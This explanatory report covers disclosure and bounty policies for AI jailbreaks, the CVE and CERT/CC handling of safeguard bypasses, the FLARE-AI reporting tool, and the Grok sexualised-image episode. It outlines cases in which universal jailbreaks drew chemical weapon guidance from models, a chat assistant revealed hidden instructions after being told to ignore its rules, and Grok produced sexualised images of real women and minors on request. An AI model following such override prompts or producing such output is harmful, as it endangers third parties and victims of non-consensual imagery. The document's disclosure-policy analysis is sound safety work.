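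Most companies leave jailbreaks out. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Jailbreaking was in scope in 27% of cases, harmful output in 45%, prompt injection in 71%, and flaws defined by traditional security goals in 91%. The paper also examined 320 recorded incidents involving these companies. Most public incidents concerned content safety, whereas companies and academic researchers paid more attention to technical vulnerabilities.

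### Google's criteria of 2023

Google published its first bug bounty criteria for AI products on 26 October 2023. Google (2023) presented them as part of its work on the voluntary commitments that it and other companies had made at the White House that July. Two vice-presidents, Richardson and Hansen (2023), announced the criteria in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*. Richardson was responsible for trust and safety, and Hansen for privacy, safety and security engineering, so their roles together covered safety, security and moderation, the three fields that jailbreaks might fall under.

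Under these criteria, Google would pay for prompt injections that a victim can't see and that change the victim's account, and for attacks that extract the exact weights of a confidential model. It would not pay for forbidden, misleading or false content produced "in your own session", and it gave jailbreaks as the example.

The exclusion depends on whose session it is. Willison later drew much the same distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection. The criteria leave out people whom the output harms later, such as the targets of malware or a fraud script.

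Google also excluded harmful uses that were "already possible with other tools", such as getting an answer that anyone can find online. Under this test of capability gain alone, a jailbreak that gave new and useful help with a pathogen could have qualified, but the rule about sessions excluded it.

The criteria belonged to a programme for "abuse risks", with rewards from $100 to $13,337. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish these risks from security vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a loophole that requires a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent in a feature that Google wants to keep. One example is changing a business's rating on Google Maps by posting many fake reviews that Google's systems don't detect. Google won't abolish reviews, so it has to make them harder to misuse.

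A jailbreak fits that description rather well, since writing text on request is also a feature that Google wants to keep and that people can misuse when the guardrails are weak. But Google put jailbreaks in a third class, content issues, along with the model's factual mistakes, and sent both to a separate reporting channel.

### The AI programme of October 2025

In October 2025 Google moved AI reports into a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program. It had already paid over $430,000 for AI-related findings, Kotsovinos and Flynn reported in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (2025). The program covers flaws in which interaction with a generative model is integral, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

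Google pays its largest rewards for reports of rogue actions, in which an attacker gets an AI product to change a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists a maximum of $20,000 for flagship products such as Search and the Gemini apps, and $15,000 for a second tier that includes AI Studio. Reports of ways to steal sensitive data through either kind of product earn up to $15,000. Google also pays for reports of model theft and of some attacks that help with phishing. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise a payment to $30,000, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

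Google excluded jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues from the programme because it classed them as content issues. It presumably meant only direct prompt injection, in which the user types the instructions and only the model's answer changes. The trade press didn't report this limit, but the exclusion can't cover every prompt injection. Google pays for attacks that change a victim's account through an AI assistant, and these may well use instructions hidden in an email.

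Under the new programme, one panel also now reviews both abuse and security findings and pays whichever reward is higher. Content issues, the third class, remain separate, and Kotsovinos and Flynn write that "our AI Safety teams" diagnose them. Google therefore treats a jailbreak as a safety problem, and the theft of a user's email through a hidden instruction as a security or abuse problem.

### Google's argument from format

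Google objects that a bounty is the wrong format for jailbreaks, but it asks people to keep reporting them. It told researchers that it "cares deeply" about jailbreaks, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

Google wants its bug bounty programme to attract reports of security and abuse problems and to provide "timely, valuable rewards" for them, as quoted by SecurityWeek. This approach works when each report identifies one defect that an engineer can reproduce, fix and close.

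Google thinks content issues are different because the fault lies in how the model behaves in general. Kotsovinos and Flynn describe the remedy as "long-term, model-wide safety training", and Google has also said that it requires people from several disciplines. To diagnose the fault, the safety team needs to know the model version and the user's context. The product's feedback tool records these details, whereas a bounty hunter may leave them out. The team presumably also learns more from trends across many reports than from one transcript. Google therefore concludes that people should report jailbreaks through the product, without payment.

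The argument's premise is that a report is about a single bad answer. A universal jailbreak is a method for getting bad answers on many subjects, and it is less obvious that long-term training and a feedback button are the best response to that.

### Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI

Microsoft accepts some reports that Google would send to the feedback button, but it normally doesn't pay for them. It extended its severity ratings to AI in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). In the current version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what it lets the attacker do to somebody else. The flaw is rated "critical" if the attacker can steal another user's data without that user doing anything, and "important" if the user has to click something first.

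Microsoft lists content issues in a separate table with 11 categories, including hate speech, self-harm, sexual content and weapons. It decides whether such a report is in scope for investigation but gives it no severity rating. For weapons, it considers whether the information is readily available to the public. Under "malicious uses", it looks for content that significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to do harm. Both are tests of capability gain, which Google's rule about sessions did not allow for.

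Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays from $250 to $30,000 for security flaws. It typically pays nothing for content issues or for prompt injections that affect only the attacker. People can still submit content issues through the same portal as security flaws, under the heading "AI derived harm", except for child sexual abuse material, which Microsoft's security centre cannot accept and people have to report elsewhere.

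Microsoft (2024) had earlier explained that it doesn't rate jailbreaks in themselves because it regards a jailbreak as a technique, whose severity should depend on its consequences. If only the person who asked sees the harmful content, Microsoft considers the incident harmful but limited. It considers the incident more severe if the system takes automated actions or if other people can see the content. The principle is sensible, but audience size is a poor measure of the consequences, since one person with working instructions for a weapon may do more harm than a thousand people who read an insult.

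Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks and model content from their disclosure programmes, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). SpaceXAI asks people to send "model issues" to a safety email address instead. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit for AI safety research, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which published the leaderboard of model safeguards in 2026.

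### The programmes that pay for jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but in programmes separate from their security bounties. Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, much as Google's does. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic limits the bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code, and asks people to email jailbreaks and other safety issues to a different address.

Anthropic announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks in August 2024. The programme was invite-only and tested safeguards that the company had not yet released. Anthropic was already running another invite-only programme for safety issues in its released models, so Axios slightly overstated the case when it reported at the time that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output.

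Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a second round, for classifiers designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The round closed on 18 May 2025, and four days later the participants moved to another invite-only programme, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats found on social media or other public sites.

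OpenAI started with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which covered ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks for the user. Researchers had to find a single prompt that made the model answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI (2025) repeated the challenge for GPT-5 and offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward.

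| Opened | Company | What researchers tested | Subject | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Anthropic | Unreleased safeguards | High-risk areas, including weapons and cybersecurity | $15,000 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | $25,000 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
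| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Biology and chemistry | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | Biology | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July | Biology | $50,000 |

OpenAI's bounty design addresses part of Google's objection. A reviewer can enter the prompt in a clean chat, ask the fixed questions, and see whether the model answers them all without triggering moderation. This gives the company a definite finding to pay for. But the company pays the full reward only for a jailbreak that gets the model to answer all the questions OpenAI has chosen.

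OpenAI also has a public Safety Bug Bounty, which it launched on 25 March 2026. Despite the name, OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from it. The programme mainly covers the following:

- prompt injections by third parties that hijack a user's AI agent at least half the time
- harmful actions by OpenAI's agents
- leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information
- ways to evade account bans and other restrictions

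Lin and colleagues would call the first of these a security problem, and the last is close to ordinary trust-and-safety work. OpenAI uses "safety" here for abuse that could do real harm but doesn't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. Its safety and security teams sort the reports together and can move them between the two programmes. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

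OpenAI gives rude language and easily found information as examples of jailbreak results that don't qualify. However, it may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This resembles Google's view of what bounties are good for, but OpenAI hasn't ruled out that a content problem could qualify.

OpenAI's rewards don't clearly rank jailbreaks below security flaws. It pays $50,000 for a universal biological jailbreak, while its base reward for a critical flaw in ChatGPT is at most $30,000. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company raised its top payment for exceptional security findings to $172,000, including bonuses.

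The paid jailbreak programmes focus on weapons. Anthropic has since added an unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Neither company has a comparable programme for jailbreaks that reliably make a chatbot write fraud scripts or an image generator undress real people.

### Confidentiality

Applicants to OpenAI's biological programme have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the April 2026 terms covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a similar rule from Anthropic's programme, which forbids participants from disclosing any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without the company's express consent.

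Anthropic may never let a researcher publish a universal jailbreak found through its private programme, but someone who finds an ordinary security flaw in its code can expect to publish it eventually. In its security policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish what they find, although it asks them to wait for its written confirmation and agree on the timing. It also promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies.

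Some of this difference is justified. Instructions for a weapon remain dangerous after the developer has fixed the jailbreak that produced them, and the same jailbreak may still work on another company's model. But that possibility is also a reason to warn the other company, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether the agreements allow a researcher to do so.

They also quote Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty and doubts that anyone should sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 programme, one commenter on the forum Hacker News was interested in the work but thought the agreement was a lot to ask.

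### Barton-Cooper and Gleave's case for a different system

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tested the reporting tools that Google prefers to a bounty. They could give an answer a thumbs-down and mark it as "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", but they got no acknowledgement and had no way to follow up. The other tool was a form for reporting unlawful content, on which Google says that submitting a report does not guarantee any action. Neither tool let them describe how a jailbreak worked. This seriously weakens Google's argument that these tools are better because of the information they capture. The model version and the user's context help explain one bad answer, but the method is the most valuable information about a universal jailbreak.

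SpaceXAI's email address worked no better for Barton-Cooper, who received only an automated reply when he used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. His screenshots included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. This is a single report, and the company may have acted on it without telling him, but a researcher who hears nothing can't know whether the flaw still exists or is safe to discuss.

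Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of liability may explain some of the silence, because a written record of a danger could help someone who later sues the developer. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favor of a bill to limit it, although the company later retreated from that position. The testimony doesn't show that any developer ignored a jailbreak report for legal reasons.

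They also reject Google's premise that repairs take a long time, writing that some methods let defenders "block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples". This is plausible for classifiers, since a developer can update a filter without retraining the main model. Anthropic's programme of May 2025 gives the claim some indirect support. The company paid people to attack classifiers before release, which would have made little sense if it couldn't use the results fairly soon. But the claim doesn't hold for every jailbreak, and Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks allows for some that will take a long time to fix.

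Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports by email from anyone, and Microsoft investigates some content issues that people submit through its security portal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore overstate the problem slightly when they write that there is no safe way to report a jailbreak outside the bounties. Their concern about legal risk is stronger, because trying to obtain harmful content breaks most usage policies, and a company's promise not to sue security researchers may not cover jailbreaks if the policy containing that promise puts them out of scope.

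They want developers to keep reporting programmes open all year and to let researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed. They would also require developers to publish the rubric they use to grade jailbreaks. A developer now grades reports about its own model, often by rules outsiders can't see, and has a reason to rate them as less serious because a serious jailbreak is bad publicity.

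For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse. A researcher would submit a jailbreak once, and specialists would grade it by a common standard. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and allow a limited period for fixes. Afterwards, it would help the researcher publish and pay a reward funded by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. The proposal is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software flaws since 1988.

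A universal jailbreak often affects several developers, so no company's bounty can solve the problem alone. A clearinghouse would address this, but its store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, and the developers would be funding the body that graded their failures. Gleave's organisation tests models for developers and governments, which gives him relevant experience but also a professional interest in how such a system develops. Britain's AI Security Institute has proposed its own reporting scheme.

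### An offensive answer and a universal jailbreak

Google's premises fit the case of a user getting a chatbot to write a slur well. The model may refuse the same prompt the next time, and reviewers often disagree about what counts as a violation, as Ganguli and colleagues found. Blocking one prompt would leave many others that work just as well. The safety team needs to know how often and in what circumstances the model writes slurs, and feedback from many users is a good way to find out. Paying for each slur would mostly encourage people to collect them. OpenAI also excludes such cases, though it pays for other jailbreaks.

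Several of the premises fail for a universal jailbreak. One report can be enough, because it describes a method that works on many requests and that the developer can test for itself. The feedback button records the wrong information. Google's older point about the user's own session is also weak, because a biological weapon would endanger people outside the conversation.

The premise about long-term work is still partly true, because blocking one universal jailbreak leaves the model able to produce the forbidden content. But ordinary security bounties have the same limitation, since nobody expects fixing one bug to remove all the others. A quick fix can make the next attack harder while the slower work continues. Google could pay for the jailbreak and also send the transcripts to the people who train the model.

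Google has a better practical reason for caution: the work of sorting reports. In October 2026 it froze submissions of product vulnerabilities to its open-source bounty because of a flood of AI-generated reports, according to *Google pauses open source bug bounty program after rise in AI submissions* (Arntz, 2026). A public bounty for jailbreaks would probably attract many weak reports too. But the flood involved software flaws, which Google considers suitable for a bounty, so it is a reason to restrict who can submit or what qualifies, not to exclude jailbreaks altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic already vet applicants and ask for universal jailbreaks.

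Those restrictions leave out jailbreaks that reliably produce one kind of serious harm, such as sexual images of real people. Such a jailbreak is reproducible and has identifiable victims, though it isn't universal, so Google's argument about format doesn't fit it well either. Microsoft might investigate a report without paying for it, and OpenAI might pay if it saw a discrete fix.

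## Britain's proposal for reporting safeguard bypasses

Software companies have long had a routine for handling flaws that outsiders find. In *From bugs to bypasses*, an AI Security Institute blog post from September 2025, Robert Kirk of the institute and Kate S of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considered how far that routine could work for AI safeguards. They broadly welcomed the jailbreak bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched.

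### How coordinated disclosure works

The routine is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Its details vary, but the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list the usual elements. (The CVE programme is the public catalogue of software flaws, and gives each one a number.) OpenAI (2025) has published a typical version for its own software. The steps are roughly these:

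1. The researcher privately notifies the supplier and describes the flaw well enough for someone else to reproduce it.
2. The supplier acknowledges the report, which OpenAI aims to do within three business days.
3. The supplier's security team checks that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is. This sorting is called triage.
4. The researcher keeps the details secret while the supplier works on a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave put the traditional length of this embargo at a few months.
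5. The supplier, or another body that the CVE programme has authorised, reserves a number for the flaw.
6. The two sides agree on a date, and the supplier publishes an advisory, often with credit to the researcher.

If the flaw affects several suppliers, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) can contact them all. The supplier gets time to fix the flaw, and the researcher can expect to publish eventually. According to Cattell and Ghosh (2024), the American drug regulator now requires makers of medical devices to run disclosure programmes.

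### What the British proposal keeps and what it leaves open

Kate S and Kirk started from the NCSC's existing Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that they also drew on the institute's experience of judging a public competition to attack AI agents. They named two kinds of programme, the Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme and the Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme. In ordinary security usage, a disclosure programme is a standing channel for reports and, unlike a bounty programme, need not pay for them.

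OpenAI's biology bounty is the paid kind. Anthropic's later programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is probably the closest company equivalent to the other kind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak to it without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it once Anthropic has agreed to the timing, and report it to other developers.

Much of the advice would suit any software company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists a clear scope, an internal review before launch, and reports that are easy to reproduce and to track, for example with unique identifiers. A clear scope probably matters more for jailbreaks than for software vulnerabilities. Someone who reads another customer's email has clearly succeeded, but an answer about a pathogen can be partly complete, so participants need to know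 how complete it must be to count.

Under the proposal, developers should deal with the weaknesses they can find themselves before they invite outsiders. They also need mature security management and disclosure procedures first. Without these, Rowe writes, they might not handle reported bypasses properly.

Kate S and Kirk also warned, with good reason, that triage could be expensive. Anyone can submit a transcript, but it may take a biologist to judge whether the answer in it is dangerous. The two officials added that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer or more secure. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security whom Rowe quotes, agreed that disclosure "on its own is not enough" and thought the harder task was keeping defences up to date.

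The proposal is least definite about what happens after a report arrives. Kate S and Kirk asked for research on how to repair a weak safeguard, how to judge severity without knowing where the model will be used, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models. They also asked how public a programme should be, what incentives participants need, and what else AI developers could borrow from cybersecurity. Software companies have working answers to most of these questions, so the proposal copies how they receive reports more fully than how they handle them.

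Companies have since started on some of them. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an agreement that lets members share information about jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use the agreement.

### Why "safeguard bypass"

The phrase "safeguard bypass" implies that the developer built a safeguard and somebody got past it, which is a large part of the case for calling jailbreaks a security problem. It also implies that the developer has to maintain the safeguard after release.

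But a bypass is something a person does, and the phrase leaves open whether the model has a vulnerability in the usual sense, a particular defect that the supplier ought to fix. Security specialists distinguish a vulnerability from an exploit, the method an attacker uses to take advantage of it. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an issue of the practitioner newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes jailbreaks as "the AI equivalent of vulnerability exploitation". On that view, the jailbreak is the exploit, and the vulnerability is whatever weakness in the safeguard lets it work.

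The wording also leaves open whether the problem is one of safety or security, and which content is harmful. NIST's 2025 definition of misuse enablement does the same. Neither covers a model that writes fraud scripts for anyone who asks, so a person who notices this has no bypass to report.

### CERT/CC's notes on jailbreaks

CERT/CC had published two vulnerability notes on jailbreaks before the British post appeared. The January note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), describes a "jailbreak vulnerability" that could make ChatGPT provide illicit or dangerous content. Kate S and Kirk's phrase leaves out the word "vulnerability", which CERT/CC used.

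The April note, CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), is a better test of the procedure because it involved many companies. Two researchers had each reported a jailbreak that worked on several models with almost no change in wording. One affected eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other affected seven of the eight. CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published the note on 25 April. This gave most of the companies seven weeks' warning, but X only 17 days.

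CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought the risk was greater because they worked on so many systems. An attacker could use them to get help with weapons, phishing emails or malicious code.

According to the note, various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but for six of the seven companies listed, it includes no statement and gives their status as "unknown". Readers can't tell which products still had the weakness. An advisory for ordinary software would normally name the repaired version.

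DeepSeek was the only company listed in the note with a published reply. It called the reported problem a "traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability", but did not deny that the jailbreak worked. Its entry for that jailbreak reads "not affected", although the same note includes DeepSeek among the affected products.

### Whether a jailbreak can get a CVE number

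The April note gives no CVE number for either jailbreak. A number would let companies, researchers and customers be sure they were discussing the same flaw, but there are arguments both for and against assigning one under the CVE programme's rules.

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability partly by harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and partly as something that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A jailbreak could meet the second part if a usage policy counts as a security policy. The program's rules also forbid the bodies that assign CVE numbers from deciding a case solely because the technology is AI.

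Another CVE programme rule counts against most jailbreaks, because under it the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Classifiers are imperfect detectors, and refusal training is no more reliable. A filter that never ran because of a programming error could qualify, but a filter that ran and misjudged a cleverly worded request probably wouldn't. The British proposal also uses the word "bypass", which the CVE programme uses for something it usually excludes.

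Under the rules, an assigning body that can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should assign a number so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus then develops, the programme has to consider changing its rules.

OpenAI assigns the CVE numbers for its own products, and it excludes jailbreaks and "policy bypasses". It calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities" in the same sentence, so it evidently accepts the word "vulnerability" but not the usual procedure for one. It also generally gives no numbers to flaws on its own servers, which would rule out most problems with ChatGPT anyway. But when a flaw is already public and the supplier declines to assign a number, a higher body in the CVE programme must decide whether it is a vulnerability.

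NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the fullest argument against assigning CVE numbers to jailbreaks. NVIDIA thinks the CVE catalogue exists to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". It argues that a jailbroken model is still turning an input into an output, as it always does, and that the failure lies in the surrounding application, which didn't detect or limit the hostile request. In its view, giving the model a CVE number would only repeat that all models are open to such attacks. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for models deliberately corrupted during training.

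NVIDIA's argument is reasonable for a file of model weights alone, but weaker for a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, which is an application with filters and account controls. NVIDIA accepts that any suitable CVE should be issued for the application, so its argument doesn't rule out a CVE that names the chatbot rather than the model.

The CVE programme seems to be heading the same way. According to minutes from the CVE Board (2025), a working group drafting AI guidance told the board that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Prompt injection in applications already receives CVE numbers, and CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists 29 vulnerabilities under the relevant category. In one from November 2026, a logged-in user could get a company's chat assistant to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore its rules.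 A jailbreaker overrides rules in much the same way, but this attack exposed the company's own confidential text, so it fits the traditional definition of a vulnerability.

### FLARE-AI and the word "flaw"

Researchers released a demonstration version of FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool, on 1 July 2026. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool and the survey of 12 reporting systems behind it. The systems' forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The survey found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a researcher a day or more.

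Longpre and colleagues prefer the word "flaw" to "vulnerability" or "bypass". They define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit policy" on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. The CVE programme's definition is similar but requires the policy to be a security policy. Without that requirement, the definition covers any jailbreak, as well as biased answers and models that simply comply with a harmful request. The works they cite for this definition include a 2025 paper on third-party flaw disclosure that Longpre also led. That paper also informed their decision to accept every kind of flaw.

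The broad word "flaw" has a drawback, which Longpre and colleagues acknowledge: defining a reportable flaw involves "normative choices about acceptable AI behavior". The term "safeguard bypass" avoids argument over those choices, because the developer already made them by putting up a safeguard.

FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs the person reporting it to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. The question about intent covers what someone could do with the flaw, so the finder's motive doesn't matter.

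The remaining questions depend on these answers. Only six fields are compulsory, but a detailed report can have up to 30. The tool then produces a file that other organisations' software can read. Based on which models are affected, it also suggests recipients, such as developers, coordinators and incident databases, and the reporter chooses which of them receive the file. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report, which reduces the risk of creating a collection of working jailbreaks that could be stolen.

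One route leads to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate the disclosure of software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, experts there review each report and coordinate disclosure with the affected companies when it is warranted. Lauren McIlvenny, a technical director at the university who advised the project, says they can issue CVE numbers and vulnerability notes. A jailbreak is more likely to receive a note than a CVE number, because CERT/CC has already published two notes on jailbreaks and it is unclear whether the CVE rules cover them.

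At launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from FLARE-AI. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers, who entered real flaws they had found, and improved the form as a result. They leave to later research whether the tool increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

### A version, a patch and an owner

Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw is in a specific version of a product, can be patched, and has someone responsible for fixing it. For example, a researcher finds that one release of a program mishandles a certain file, the company corrects the code, and customers install the next release. Jailbreaks meet none of these three conditions, but neither do some software flaws.

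It can be hard to tell which version of an AI system a jailbreak affects. AI developers told Longpre and colleagues that "Claude" can mean several families of models, in different versions and modes, which people reach through Anthropic's website or another company's product. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. The same prompt may also work once and then fail, so Cattell and Ghosh argue that a report about machine learning has to meet a standard of statistical validity. OpenAI's safety bounty already sets such a standard for some prompt injections. A better form and repeated trials can deal with these inconveniences.

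Patching is a more serious difficulty. An early CSET report on the subject pointed out that these models are shaped by data rather than by a programmer's logic, so their vulnerabilities are harder to identify precisely. There may be no faulty line of code to correct, and a developer who blocks a jailbreak may soon meet a reworded version of it. The NCSC later gave a similar warning about prompt injection, quoted by CyberScoop, that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

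Defenders of the analogy can reply that software disclosure has never required complete fixes. The CVE rules allow a new number for a vulnerability that remains after an incomplete fix, and recommend assigning numbers whether or not a fix exists. A company can therefore acknowledge a jailbreak, make it harder to use and publish an advisory without claiming to have fixed the model completely.

This reply is right about publication but less convincing about counting. The catalogue counts two vulnerabilities separately if a supplier can fix one without fixing the other. A classifier update may stop both wordings of a similar jailbreak or only one, and the developer may not know which until somebody tries them. When in doubt, the rules call for a single number, but that number could cover an open-ended family of prompts, and nobody could confidently mark it as fixed. Software disclosure can treat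 incomplete repairs as exceptions, but they may be the usual result for jailbreaks.

Shared ownership is a more familiar problem, because many software products contain the same faulty component. CERT/CC exists largely to coordinate such cases. Under the CVE rules, products get separate numbers unless they share the vulnerable code. A jailbreak that works on models from several companies might therefore need several numbers, which would be clumsy but workable. Judging by the April note, getting the companies to answer is harder than assigning the numbers.

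Whether a jailbreak is a flaw may depend on the developer's policy. A prompt that produces erotic chat gets around one of Anthropic's rules, but a company that allows erotic chat has nothing to fix. Similarly, under the CVE rules for software, a physical attack on a device normally counts as a vulnerability only if the supplier has a feature, claim or policy that defends against it. In both cases, the supplier that promises least has the fewest flaws to report. This is tolerable when the buyer of a device bears the risk and can choose a better-protected one, but the people shown in fake sexual images did not choose the image generator or agree to its rules.

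## Grok's sexualised images and the law on online services

Around the start of 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, and Grok posted them on the social network X. Elon Musk controlled both xAI and X. A scheme for reporting safeguard bypasses would have helped little, because users could get the images just by asking. Most of the authorities that intervened were regulators of online services and personal data. They investigated whether the companies had done enough to stop people from making and sharing illegal content.

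### What happened on X

Users needed very little skill. They replied to somebody's photo, tagged the Grok account and typed a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok publicly replied with an altered picture. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* says that ordinary photos posted online were enough, and that the people depicted included women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes images that showed children undressed, in sexual positions and sometimes being physically hurt.

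Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January. Two days later, Jaruszewski (2026), in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes*, reported that Grok was still making sexualised images of famous women and minors. On 9 January xAI limited image generation to paying users, who could still make the images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and the Philippines followed on 16 January.

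Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January. Three days later, it reported that X had said new measures would prevent the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed this but continued to investigate. According to the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom also planned an audit for February and March, in which its researchers would use X and Grok through Ofcom-managed accounts and devices.

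### How many images Grok made

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The group randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X in the 11 days from 29 December. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The figure for children comes from roughly 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

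The group counted realistic pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and it did not look at the users' requests. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show people who had agreed to them. Vergnolle calls the 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, but some may not meet the legal definition.

A more cautious New York Times estimate in January 2026 found that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. The campaign group's estimate was 65%, but it covered men, women and children. Even the lower estimate comes to 1.8 million images, or more than 8,000 an hour, far more than victims could report one at a time.

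### How moderation works

Trust-and-safety work starts with a rule, and xAI's usage policy already forbade pornographic depictions of real people. British law already made it an offence to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, including one made with AI, and on 6 February 2026 it also became unlawful to create or request such an image (Ofcom, 2026).

The service then has to find violations, using reports from the public, classifiers, or lists of digital fingerprints taken from images already identified as illegal. Fingerprints can stop people from reposting a known picture, but they can't identify one that Grok has just made. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes, which are realistic fakes made with AI.

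When the service finds a violation, it removes the content and may act against the account. It also has to handle complaints from people who want something taken down and from people who think it removed their post by mistake.

Britain's Online Safety Act makes much of this routine a legal duty. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), a service on which users share content must assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the worst kinds. It must also minimise how long such content stays up, remove it swiftly once aware of it, make reporting easy and take appropriate action on complaints. The duties to assess risk and prevent exposure apply before anyone posts an illegal image.

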